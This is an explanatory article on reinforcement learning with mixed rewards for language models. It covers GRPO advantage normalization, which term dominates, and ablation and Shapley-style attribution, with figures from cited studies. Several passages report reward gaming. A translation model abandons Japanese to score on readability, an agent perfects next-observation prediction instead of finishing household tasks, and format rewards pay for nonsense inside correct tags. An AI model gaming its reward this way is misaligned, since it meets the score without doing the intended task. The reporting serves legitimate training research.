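# Which reward component dominates when a language model is trained on mixed rewards: the ablation evidence

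## What is a mixed reward, and what does it mean for one part to dominate?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it writes. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They give it questions, score the answers it writes, and adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is called the reward. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to supply a perfect answer for the model to copy.

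A developer who trains a language model on mathematics wants right answers, but also wants each answer in a fixed place where a program can find it, and may want the response to stay under some length. Developers usually score each of these separately and add the scores, and the sum is a mixed reward. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* reports that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with two types of reward, one for accuracy and one for format. Other mixtures have more components. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists six for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The right final answer earns 2.0. Including all the required tags, following the expected structure and giving some number as the answer earn 0.5 each, and non-empty reasoning and answer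 blocks earn 0.1 each. A wrong answer that meets all the other criteria therefore earns 1.7 out of a possible 3.7.

Developers need to know which of those terms shaped the finished model. If most of a gain in measured accuracy came from the format term, the model may have learned mainly to present its answers properly, and a developer who spends months improving the answer checker is working on the wrong part. Researchers usually investigate this by ablation, which means training again with one term missing, alone, or at a different weight, and comparing the results. To interpret these comparisons, readers need to know how a reward changes the model and which of several things the writer means by "dominate".

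### From a prompt to an update

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic training loop. The model in training, called the policy, receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several complete responses, called rollouts. A program or a second model then scores each rollout. In *GDPO*, an NVIDIA paper on rewards with several parts, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) drew four rollouts per question when training models to call software tools and 16 when training them on competition mathematics.

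Next, the training code converts the rewards into advantages. An advantage is a number whose sign determines whether the update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in a rollout, and whose size determines how strongly. A cap limits how far the policy can move in one update. The cycle repeats with new prompts and new rollouts, for 100 steps in the tool-calling runs of Liu and colleagues and 500 in their mathematics runs.

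This conversion is needed because a raw reward means little by itself. A score of 0.6 is excellent on a problem that the policy nearly always fails and poor on an easy one. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, drops that network and instead compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. Lambert explains that the policy becomes more like the answers that did well within the group and less like the others. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers who use several rewards generally add them up and apply GRPO directly to the total.

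Each rollout's reward terms are combined into a single number before the update, so the update contains no record of how much each term contributed.

### Correctness, format, rubric and length

A correctness term is a reward for a final answer, program or tool call that passes an automatic check. In their mathematics runs, Liu and colleagues set it to 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, they gave partial credit, using the share of test cases that the code passed.

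A format term rewards the model for following the required output structure. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support decisions about hospital patients, gives a reward of 1 if the response matches a text pattern with tagged blocks for the reasoning and the answer, and 0 otherwise. This checks only the structure, so nonsense inside the right tags also gets 1.

For open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer, developers use a rubric term, in which a judge model scores the response against a list of written criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something desirable and negative for something harmful. The judge decides yes or no on each criterion, so the reward depends on the judge as well as the response. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided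 by the total of the positive weights. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and −4 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A response that does the first and the third earns (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 0.125.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a stricter rubric for web-search agents in *Chaining the Evidence*. They split a hard question into single facts and reward the share of facts for which the agent names the people or things involved, cites pages that support the claim, and links the fact to the final answer through other supported facts.

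Finally, a length term depends on the number of tokens. In Liu and colleagues' version, it is 1 for a response of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for a longer one. Format and length terms are the most common auxiliary terms, which are terms developers add to support the main objective.

Rewards labeled "correctness plus format" can include format in different ways. *CLR-voyance* adds its format point to the rubric score with equal weight. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) subtracts a format penalty from the share of rubric items satisfied. Zhang and colleagues use format as a gate, so a rollout with a format error gets 0 whatever else it achieved. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), on training models not to invent facts in long answers, returns a fixed penalty for a malformed response without calling the judge. A gate does not appear in the sum, so an experimenter who deletes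 every format term from the sum may still be training on format.

Another arrangement is the conditioned reward, which is given only when a different term, usually correctness, is satisfied. In *Think Right* (2025), which trains models to match the length of their reasoning to the problem's difficulty, a short wrong answer gets no length reward.

### The sum and the advantage

In the simplest and most common case the mixed reward is a weighted sum,

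r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wn·rn

where r1 to rn are the terms and w1 to wn their weights. A weight means nothing without the scale of its term. In the tool-calling runs of Liu and colleagues, correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so equal weights give correctness six times the range.

GRPO then computes the advantage of each rollout as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

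The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. It is zero when all rollouts get the same reward, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero (*OR Else*, 2026).

An invented group of four rollouts shows the formula at work. Correctness has weight 2 and format weight 0.5.

| Rollout | Correct? | Right format? | Reward | Advantage |
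|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 2.5 | +1.21 |
| B | yes | no | 2.0 | +0.73 |
| C | no | yes | 0.5 | −0.73 |
| D | no | no | 0.0 | −1.21 |

The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation 1.03. Correctness moves each advantage up or down by 0.97 and format moves it by 0.24, the four-to-one ratio expected from the weights.

If we delete the correctness term and keep format at weight 0.5, the rewards become 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages become +1, −1, +1 and −1. The push from format grows from 0.24 to 1, even though its weight is unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the remaining rewards. This means only the ratios between weights matter, so a term on its own trains the policy the same way at weight 0.1 as at weight 10. It also means that an ablation that removes one term under GRPO amplifies the ones that stay.

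Using a single total also means that two rollouts with the same sum get identical advantages, even if the reward came from correctness in one and good form in the other. Liu and colleagues and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) both propose changes to the algorithm to recover this distinction.

### Three meanings of "dominate"

In one sense, the dominant term is the one most correlated with the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the terms vary independently and the groups are large, this correlation is the term's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. (If the terms are correlated, their covariances enter as well.) In the table above, that gives 0.97 for correctness and 0.24 for format. A term whose scores vary a lot can therefore dominate in this sense despite a modest weight, as *Decomposer* (2026), on turning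 sheet music into programs, also warns. Measuring this correlation requires only the reward logs of a single run, but it describes what the updates responded to at each moment rather than what the model could do after training.

In a second sense, the dominant term is the one whose removal lowers performance most. Most ablation tables report this, but it is defined only relative to a chosen metric. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026) trains a small model to play patients with substance use disorders, with one reward for attending to a description of the patient's thinking, another for attending to the counsellor's question, and a third for length. The run with only the first reward matched the patient description best, and the run with only the second matched the question best. Measured by word overlap, the full mixture scored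 below each of these runs on the criterion that run was trained for, though it was among the best at keeping to the target length. Results like these don't identify one reward as dominant overall, because the best run changes with the metric.

In the third sense, a term dominates when it conflicts with another and the policy satisfies it at the other's expense. Liu and colleagues observed a clear case when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for correctness and length. The two conflict because long reasoning helps on hard problems, but the length term penalizes it. Within roughly the first 100 steps, the policy reached a full score on length while its correctness score fell. They attribute this to shorter answers being easier to learn than correct ones.

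That run also shows that the dominant component can depend on which sense of "dominate" is used. Length prevailed early, when the two rewards conflicted. Later, nearly every rollout fitted the limit, so the length term barely differed between rollouts, and by the formula for the advantage, most of the remaining signal must have come from correctness. Someone who looked only at correlations late in the run would call correctness dominant and miss the earlier period when length prevailed.

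Correlation, removal and conflict can each identify a different dominant component in the same run. Suppose, in a hypothetical run, that a policy trains on easy arithmetic with correctness, format and length terms. After a few steps, nearly all its answers are right and nearly all have the required tags, so the rollouts differ mostly in length, and length dominates by correlation with the advantage. Format dominates by removal, because without the format term the policy never learns the tags, the benchmark's answer checker cannot find most of its answers, and measured accuracy drops by 30 points, far more than after any other removal. Correctness dominates by conflict, because on the few problems where a right answer needs more tokens than the limit allows, the policy exceeds the limit and gets the answer right.

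Even when the different senses of dominance agree on which component dominates, the model may have become better or worse overall. Ichihara and colleagues used GRPO to train three models to translate English into Japanese, with a reward that summed a translation-accuracy score and a readability score. Readability rose and accuracy fell in all three. One of them, a Llama model, stopped writing Japanese altogether, which satisfied the readability score because English text contains no difficult Japanese words. A judge model that weighed both qualities preferred the trained Llama model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. For Sarashina, a Japanese model trained on the same reward, the figure was 66.0%.

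### What each ablation design can show

The most common design is the leave-one-out ablation, which removes one term and keeps the rest. The term's marginal value is the score of the full mixture minus the score without that term. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that response length stayed within a narrow band under the full reward but grew out of control without the length penalty. This design is right for a developer who wants to know whether a component can be removed. However, it measures a term only alongside all the others, so the term looks useless if another one does the same job.

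A single-term run uses one reward alone to show what that term can teach. In *From Refuse to Richness*, a reward for factual support alone raised grounding (how well the response is supported by its sources), while coverage of the rubric stayed at or below its starting level. A rubric reward alone raised coverage, but grounding collapsed. The variants shared the same starting model, prompts, rollout settings and format gate, so the contrast is fairly clean. But the collapse is partly due to the absence of a factual reward, and the rubric reward might not cause it when the two are combined. A lone term also trains at full strength whatever its weight, so the run doesn't show how much that term contributes at weight 0.1 in a mixture.

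With a weight sweep the experimenter trains several times and changes only one weight. Liu and colleagues held correctness at 1 and tried length at 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A sweep can reveal thresholds that a simple on-off comparison would miss. It needs care when terms are conditioned on each other. Zhang and colleagues control their mixture with one number, α:

reward = (1 − α)·correctness + α·correctness·rubric

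Raising α shifts payment from being right to being right with good evidence. At α = 0 the rubric disappears. At α = 1 the rubric still pays only for correct answers, so no setting of α removes correctness, and a sweep over it cannot tell anyone what the rubric would do alone. (They settled on 0.3.)

Branching is the best design for testing when in training a reward term matters. The experimenter saves the policy partway through training, then continues it once with the term and once without. Because the two branches share a history, any difference between them comes from the reward after the split or from chance. Branching can therefore show whether a format term still has an effect once the policy has learned the format. It can't measure what the policy learned from the term before the split, because both branches start with those habits. An early split and a late one may well give opposite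 results.

All four designs compare trained models, and training the same model twice on the same reward gives slightly different results, so a small gap between single runs may be due to chance.

### When two terms do the same job

In this invented example, a model gets 40% of a set of mathematics problems right before training. The experimenters train it with a format term only, with a correctness term only, and with both.

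| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 40 |
| Format only | 55 |
| Correctness only | 60 |
| Both | 62 |

Leave-one-out compares the last row with the two above it. Removing correctness lowers the score by 7 points (62 to 55), and removing format lowers it by 2 (62 to 60). These drops add up to 9 points, but training on both terms gained 22. In the single-term runs, correctness alone adds 20 points and format alone adds 15, and their total of 35 is more than the actual gain.

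Overlap explains both discrepancies. Suppose the untrained model often works out the right answer but writes it outside the box that the checker reads. Both terms teach the model to use the box, since an answer outside it gets no reward from either one. Suppose this habit adds 13 points, the better mathematics taught only by the correctness term adds 7, and the remaining irregularities fixed only by the format term add 2. Together these make up the full gain of 22. Each single-term run includes all 13 shared points, so adding the two gains counts those points twice. In leave-one-out, the remaining term still supplies the 13 points, so neither removal reveals them and the method understates both terms.

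The standard compromise is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each term adds across every possible order of adding them. Correctness adds 20 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, for an average of 13.5. Format adds 15 or 2, for an average of 8.5. These shares sum to 22, the total gain from both terms. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods for explaining what models respond to, identifies this property as the one that distinguishes the Shapley value from removing or adding parts singly. The rule splits the 13 shared points equally because it treats the terms alike, but this is a convention, and no experiment could show that an equal split is right. For a developer who wants to drop the format term, the relevant figure is the 2 points it adds after correctness, while one who can build only one term needs to compare 20 with 15.

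With two terms, all three methods give the same order and the same gap of 5 points. With three or more, the methods can rank the terms differently. Suppose two format checks do the same job and add 10 points whether one or both are present, while a length term adds 1 point (these numbers are also invented). Leave-one-out gives each check 0 and ranks length first. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that leave-one-out likewise assigns zero to two parts of a language model if they play the same critical role and one would suffice. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) describes the same failure in finance, and *ModelLens* (2026) reports a milder form, in which a model's name and its description were each useful inputs alone but much less so together. Real reward mixtures are prone to this problem. Of the six GSM8K components in *GRPO Training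 Dynamics for Small Language Models*, four concern tags, structure or non-empty blocks, so deleting any one of them leaves three others that teach much the same thing.

Reward terms can also depend on each other, in which case leave-one-out overstates their individual contributions. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner model that divides up a question and worker models that carry out the pieces. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, accuracy was 47.00 at baseline, 47.60 with separate credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only, and 50.76 with both. Removing the planner's credit lowers accuracy by 2.76 points and removing the workers' lowers it by 3.16. These drops add up to 5.92, although both credits together raise accuracy by only 3.76. Alone, they add 0.60 and 1.00. This pattern is the opposite of the overlap case, though the differences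 of about a point are small enough that chance could account for some of them.

Finding out whether reward terms overlap or depend on each other requires testing their combinations, and the number of combinations doubles with every added term. Leave-one-out on the six GSM8K components takes seven training runs, while testing every combination takes 63, not counting the untrained model. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) evaluated all 16 combinations of four parts for agents that answer questions by searching. It could do this without new training because its parts are stages of the agent's work, and each stage can be switched between the trained and the untrained model. Each new mixture of reward terms requires another training run.

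## Why can a reward term with a small weight steer the training?

A reward term with a small weight can steer training partly because of how GRPO calculates advantages. The weight limits how much the term can add to a rollout's reward, but GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so a term matters only if some rollouts score differently on it. Suppose every rollout in a group earns a 5-point term, half also earn a 0.1-point term, and their rewards are otherwise equal. The 0.1-point term then determines every advantage in the group, and the 5-point term has no effect.

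### From spread to influence

Ichihara and colleagues' formula for a term's correlation with the advantage makes this precise, and its full form also covers terms that vary together. A term's within-group spread is its standard deviation across the rollouts for one prompt. Let s1 be the spread of a term r1, with its weight included, and let s be the spread of the total reward r. The covariance of two terms is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of r1 with itself is its variance, s1². Let c1 be the sum of r1's covariances with all the other terms.

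Since r is the sum of the terms, the covariance of r1 with r is s1² + c1. The advantage is r minus the group mean, divided by s. Subtracting a constant leaves a covariance unchanged, and dividing r by s divides the covariance by s too, so the covariance of r1 with the advantage is (s1² + c1) / s. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the advantage has a standard deviation of 1 by construction. Therefore

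correlation of r1 with the advantage = (s1² + c1) / (s1 · s)

If the terms are uncorrelated, c1 is zero and the formula reduces to s1 / s, the ratio of the term's spread to the total spread. The squares of these ratios, not the ratios themselves, add up to 1, because the variances of uncorrelated terms add up to the variance of the total. The proof assumes very large groups. In a group of four or sixteen rollouts, the formula uses that group's own variances and covariances, so a term's influence varies from one prompt to the next.

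Doubling the weight doubles s1, but s1 also depends on how much the raw scores vary. The developer doesn't choose that variation, and it changes as the policy learns.

The covariances can reverse a term's effect. Suppose correctness has a spread of 0.5, a second term has a spread of 0.1, and the correlation between them is −0.5. Their covariance is then −0.025, which is larger in magnitude than the second term's own variance of 0.01. As a result, the second term's correlation with the advantage is about −0.33, and GRPO pushes the policy towards lower scores on that term even though its weight is positive.

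### Eight rollouts, two terms

This example uses invented numbers: a group of eight rollouts, a correctness term of 0 or 1, and an uncorrelated rubric term with a spread of 0.1. The correlations follow from the formula.

| Correct rollouts | Spread of correctness | Correlation of correctness with the advantage | Correlation of the rubric with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
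| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | none | 1.00 |

When half the answers are right, the rubric has little influence. A rollout that scores 0.1 above the group's rubric average gains 0.1 / 0.51, or about 0.2, in advantage. When all eight answers are wrong, correctness no longer distinguishes the rollouts and the total spread shrinks to the rubric's own 0.1, so the same rollout gains 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. Its rubric score now counts for five times as much, although the reward function is unchanged. Because only the rubric score varies within this group, cutting its weight to a tenth would not change the last row. The same happens when all eight are right.

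A reward term with a small weight can steer training through prompts where all of the policy's sampled responses fail or all of them succeed. How often this happens depends on how hard the prompts are for that policy.

A reward term is saturated when nearly every rollout satisfies it. If all eight rollouts in a group have the required tags, the format reward has zero spread and contributes nothing to the update, whether its weight is 0.1 or 10. If one of the eight drops a tag and the other rewards are equal, that rollout's advantage is −2.65. A saturated format term may therefore keep the model using the tags even though it contributes nothing to most updates.

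### Readability against accuracy

The translation runs of Ichihara and colleagues show how a difference in spread between rewards can steer training. They measured accuracy with BLEURT, a learned score that compares a translation with a reference, and added it to the readability score without weighting either. GRPO raised the readability of Llama's Japanese from 0.67 to 0.90, while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

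Readability varied more than BLEURT. On the test set, Llama's readability scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.23, depending on the kind of text, against 0.05 to 0.09 for BLEURT. These figures are for translations of different sentences rather than rollouts for one prompt. But the training curves for Sarashina, the Japanese model, also show readability varying more than BLEURT throughout.

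If readability's standard deviation is three times accuracy's and the two scores are uncorrelated, the formula gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.95 for readability and 0.32 for accuracy. Accuracy should then improve slowly rather than fall. Its correlation with the advantage becomes negative only if the correlation between the two scores is below −1/3. The paper attributes the fall to the difference in variance. It also reports that the two scores were negatively correlated during training with its own method, though far from −1. One can infer from the formula that this negative correlation explains the fall under GRPO, but the paper didn't test this.

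The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, computes a separate advantage for each term and adds them. Each term's advantage then has a standard deviation of 1, so uncorrelated terms have equal influence. Llama trained this way scored 0.66 on BLEURT and 0.69 on readability, both small gains. The judge model rated its translations better than the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate for Llama trained with GRPO.

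A large spread probably isn't the full explanation. When Llama was trained to translate into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of outputs in some other language from 14.7% to 68.7%. Adding a heavy penalty for output that wasn't Chinese cut that share to 1.2%, and the judge then preferred the GRPO model to the untrained one 71.5% of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0% with the same penalty. Removing this easy way to raise the readability score did nearly as much as changing the algorithm. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, plain GRPO raised Japanese readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left BLEURT at 0.68. A large spread gives a term more influence, but the damage also seems to require an easy way to score well on that term at the other's expense.

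### Adding first or normalizing first

Liu and colleagues have a different objection to summing, which is that it merges outcomes a developer would want to keep apart. Suppose two rollouts are scored on two terms that are each 0 or 1. If one rollout satisfies neither term and the other satisfies one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. (They divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which is why the figure isn't 1.) If the better rollout satisfies both terms, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between meeting one requirement and meeting two.

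Their method, GDPO, normalizes each term within the group before multiplying it by its weight and adding the results. It then normalizes the sums across the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add more terms. Some of their runs failed to converge without this last step. In the two-rollout example, meeting both requirements now gives ±1.41 before the batch step, and meeting one still gives ±0.71.

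Normalizing each term separately also distinguishes rollouts that earned the same total in different ways. In this made-up group of four rollouts, one is correct and two others have the right format. Both terms have weight 1, and the last column leaves out the batch step.

| Rollout | Correct? | Right format? | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | +0.58 | +0.73 |
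| B | no | yes | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | no | yes | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | no | no | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Summing the rewards before normalizing treats A, B and C alike, while normalizing each reward separately favors A, because fewer rollouts in this group are correct than have the right format. If two rollouts had been correct and only one of the others well formatted, separate normalization would have favored the well-formatted one.

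The method doesn't separate every tie. Suppose one term scores three rollouts 1, 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0, 0 and 1, so their totals are equal. If the terms have equal weights, each rollout's two normalized scores are equal and opposite, so all three advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues say that the method gives nonzero advantages in this case.

### What happened to format in the tool-calling runs

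Repeated runs are rare in this literature, but in the tool-calling experiment Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model five times with each of these methods. The reward was the sum of a correctness term and a format term. They tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. One of the methods was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, a variant that some developers prefer for other reasons. The figures are averages over the five runs.

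| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

Removing the division lowered accuracy by less than a point but reduced the average format score to 0%. All five runs must have ended at 0% to produce that average, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. GDPO's lead over GRPO, 2.6 points in accuracy and 4.3 in format, is harder to judge because the benchmark averages don't include a measure of how much the runs differed.

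The GDPO paper attributes the method's lead to its finer distinctions between rollouts. This doesn't explain the format failure, because removing the standard deviation from GRPO also produces slightly more distinct advantages than ordinary GRPO. The paper suggests that the format failure may occur because this removal can make training unstable.

Ichihara and colleagues prove that removing the division by the standard deviation leaves every term's correlation with the advantage unchanged, so format can't have lost influence relative to correctness within any one group. But removing it does change the strength of one group relative to another. In a group of four where all rollouts score the same on correctness and only one has the right format, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 with the division and +0.75 without it. In another group, where two rollouts score 3 on correctness, two score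 −3, and all score the same on format, the advantages are ±1 with the division and ±3 without it. In these examples, removing the division makes the advantage from format about seven times smaller relative to the advantage from correctness.

This would explain why the policy learned format slowly or not at all. It wouldn't by itself explain a drop from 4.74% to 0, which would also require rollouts with the full structure to do worse on correctness. Both explanations are inferences that the experiment didn't test.

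### Collapse at three different weights

Dividing by a small spread helped the policy learn something it needed in the tool-calling runs, but the same division destroyed the policy in an experiment with agents. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment. An episode lasts up to 50 steps and earns 10 points if the model finishes the task and 0 if it fails. Because early attempts mostly fail, the policy has little to learn from, and a common remedy is a shaping reward, a small extra reward given during the episode. Wang had the model predict features of its next observation, such as its location, checked each prediction by rule, and added a reward equal to a weight λ times the improvement in the prediction score since the previous step.

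Over an episode, the rewards for changes in score sum to λ times the difference between the last score and the first, because the intermediate scores cancel. They therefore change the total reward by at most λ. At λ = 0.1, that is 1% of the reward for finishing a task.

The 4-billion-parameter model still ended with a success rate of 1% or less when the shaping reward's weight λ was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, against 49.5% without the shaping reward. By then its predictions were always right, but its episodes ran to the full 50 steps without finishing the task. The study's title refers to an old neuroscience puzzle about why a creature that minimizes surprise doesn't stay in a dark room, where everything is predictable.

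Wang had registered the prediction that λ would make no difference before the runs finished. It rests on groups in which every attempt fails. The task reward is the same for all of them and drops out, which leaves λ times each rollout's accumulated prediction score, p. The advantage is then

λ · (p − mean of p) / (λ · spread of p) = (p − mean of p) / (spread of p)

and λ has cancelled. The policy receives a full-strength push towards predictability, success becomes rarer, and more groups consist entirely of failures.

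Two details limit how far this result carries over. Advantages in the all-fail groups reached 7 to 9 only because the training code normalized all the steps of the four rollouts together, up to 200 values. With one reward per rollout, no advantage in a group of four can exceed 2. The cancellation also requires the shaping reward to outweigh other differences between failed attempts, but the agents lost 0.1 for each invalid action, which is large compared with λ = 0.01. Wang concedes that comparing runs with different λ can't separate the effect of this penalty from that of the shaping reward, but points out that agents trained with the same penalty and no shaping reward never collapsed.

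Stronger evidence comes from changing one ingredient at a time. Without division by the standard deviation, success was 51.6% with the shaping reward and 52.6% without it, so the shaping reward made little difference. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6% success. A reward for the model's stated confidence caused no collapse even with the division, as expected, because it saturated almost at once and left no spread to amplify.

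Wang is an independent researcher who worked alone, used one family of models, and ran most of these variants only once. The evidence for the collapse itself is stronger, since it occurred in eleven runs that kept both the shaping reward and the division, across three model sizes and several group sizes.

Together with the tool-calling results, this suggests that the division can help or hurt, because when the main reward is tied, it gives full strength to whatever still varies. That could be format for the tool-calling model, which needed to learn it, but for the household agent it was predictability, which the agent could perfect without finishing any task.

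### Measuring the push from each reward

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured each reward's influence more directly than correlations can, by computing how strongly it drove the token probabilities during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. One reward was the share of rollouts with the same final answer as the rollout being scored, plus a small bonus for a boxed answer. The other, self-certainty, was higher when the model spread its probability over fewer possible next tokens.

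The two rewards had equal weights but different scales. Adding them before normalizing made the push from self-certainty 10 to 20 times as strong as the push from agreement throughout training. Normalizing each separately made the two pushes similar in strength, with agreement's slightly stronger. The runs were otherwise the same, and all included an extra penalty meant to keep the model's outputs varied.

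| Order of operations | Best accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Accuracy at step 280 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalize | 69.4 | 46.5 |
| Normalize, then add | 73.0 | 67.2 |

Each row is a single run, so the gap of 3.6 points at the peak could be chance. The gap of 20.7 points at step 280 is more convincing, particularly since the measured imbalance could explain it. But separate normalization alone did not make training stable. Without the extra penalty, a run with separately normalized rewards fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

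### What separate normalization costs

Normalizing each term separately reweights them. In the group with four correct rollouts out of eight, it raises the rubric's correlation with the advantage from 0.20 to 0.71 and lowers that of correctness from 0.98 to 0.71. This helps if the rubric scores carry information, but it can also amplify noise. If the judge sees no real difference between the rollouts and its scores vary by 0.01 through chance, separate normalization raises the correlation of that noise with the advantage from 0.02 to 0.71, the same as correctness.

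One of Wang's runs suggests how harmful amplified noise can be. It replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of the same variance, which the policy could not influence, and the success rate fell to 23.4%, about 26 points below the baseline. This run used ordinary GRPO, which amplifies such noise mainly when every attempt in a group fails, whereas separate normalization can amplify a noisy term in any group.

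Separate normalization can also help when some rewards are noisier than others. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 options with three rewards, all built on the same underlying value for each option but with random noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. Under GRPO the noisiest reward dominated, and the policy learned the other two slowly or not at all, while under MO-GRPO it learned all three. So separate normalization helps when the noise is in the term with the large spread and hurts when it is in the term with the small one, and a developer can't tell from the spreads alone which case applies.

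Normalizing each reward separately can also erase priorities that developers express through the scale of a reward. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, format has a weight of 0.1, and only one answer, a correct one, misses a tag. Ordinary GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +0.84. MO-GRPO divides out the 0.1 and adds the terms equally, which gives 1 − 2.65 = −1.65. The update therefore discourages a correct answer because of a missing tag. GDPO applies the weight after normalizing and gets +0.74 before the batch step. Even then, moderate changes to a weight had little effect in the length experiments of Liu and colleagues. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that treating rewards equally is a problem when one objective matters more or one reward model is less reliable, and they suggest adding weights.

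When two terms conflict, giving them equal influence can also leave the model almost unchanged. The same team trained Qwen2.5-3B to follow instructions using two rewards. One came from a reward model that tends to give long answers higher scores, and the other rewarded staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36, while MO-GRPO ended with a quality score of 5.51 and a length score of 0.44. They regard staying near the starting model as the right result when both rewards matter, but a developer could have got almost the same scores without training.

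Separate normalization also doesn't fix the problem with groups in which every attempt fails, because correctness still contributes nothing there and the other term still has a spread of 1. Wang tried a version that normalized the shaping reward separately and then multiplied it by 0.1. The agents didn't collapse, but on a final test of 140 tasks, two runs succeeded 27.9% and 32.1% of the time, against 42.9% and 40.7% for matching runs without the shaping reward. By Wang's standard, these gaps are too small to be conclusive.

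A fixed scale avoids some of this. Ichihara and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of each translation score once, on older data, and used those constants throughout training. Readability no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, and the results were only slightly behind MO-GRPO's. They concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. A constant divisor doesn't shrink when a group's scores are nearly equal, so it shouldn't turn small accidental differences into large advantages. However, estimating the constants requires an extra pass over the data, and the right values depend on the material. Llama's readability averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts, and they warn that such differences can make training with fixed constants unstable.

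## What happens when the correctness term is removed?

Removing the correctness term from a mathematics reward often reduces accuracy less than one would expect. Several teams have trained models on mathematics problems by rewarding only format, length or the model's own confidence. Test accuracy still rose, in some cases by as much as it did with an answer check. The size of the gain depends largely on the kinds of errors the untrained model makes.

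### Fifteen steps of learning format

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. They compared three rewards. The correctness reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 1 if the response puts valid mathematics, even a wrong answer, in the LaTeX box where the prompt asks for the final answer. It is 0 if the box is empty or contains a garbled expression such as "x +* 2". The third reward adds a length term to the format reward.

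Each model's score is its average across MATH500 (500 competition problems), AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 (30 harder problems). The format-only run kept pace with the correctness run for about the first 15 steps, which produced about 85% of the total gain. After that, the format-only run barely improved through step 100, while the correctness run pulled ahead.

Saturation would produce this plateau. In a related test, 96.3% of the format-only model's responses to MATH500 had the right format. If failures were independent, all eight rollouts would be well formatted in about 74% of groups, and those groups would contribute nothing to the update. The remaining groups could only reinforce formatting. The correctness reward also trains the model to use the format, and the correctness run reached 95.0% on the same measure. But that reward still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones after the model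 has learned the format.

The team repeated the comparison on five other models. The last column below shows the gain from format-only training divided by the gain from correctness training.

| Model | Untrained | Format only | Format and length | Correctness | Share of gain from format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 91% |
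| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 | 44% |

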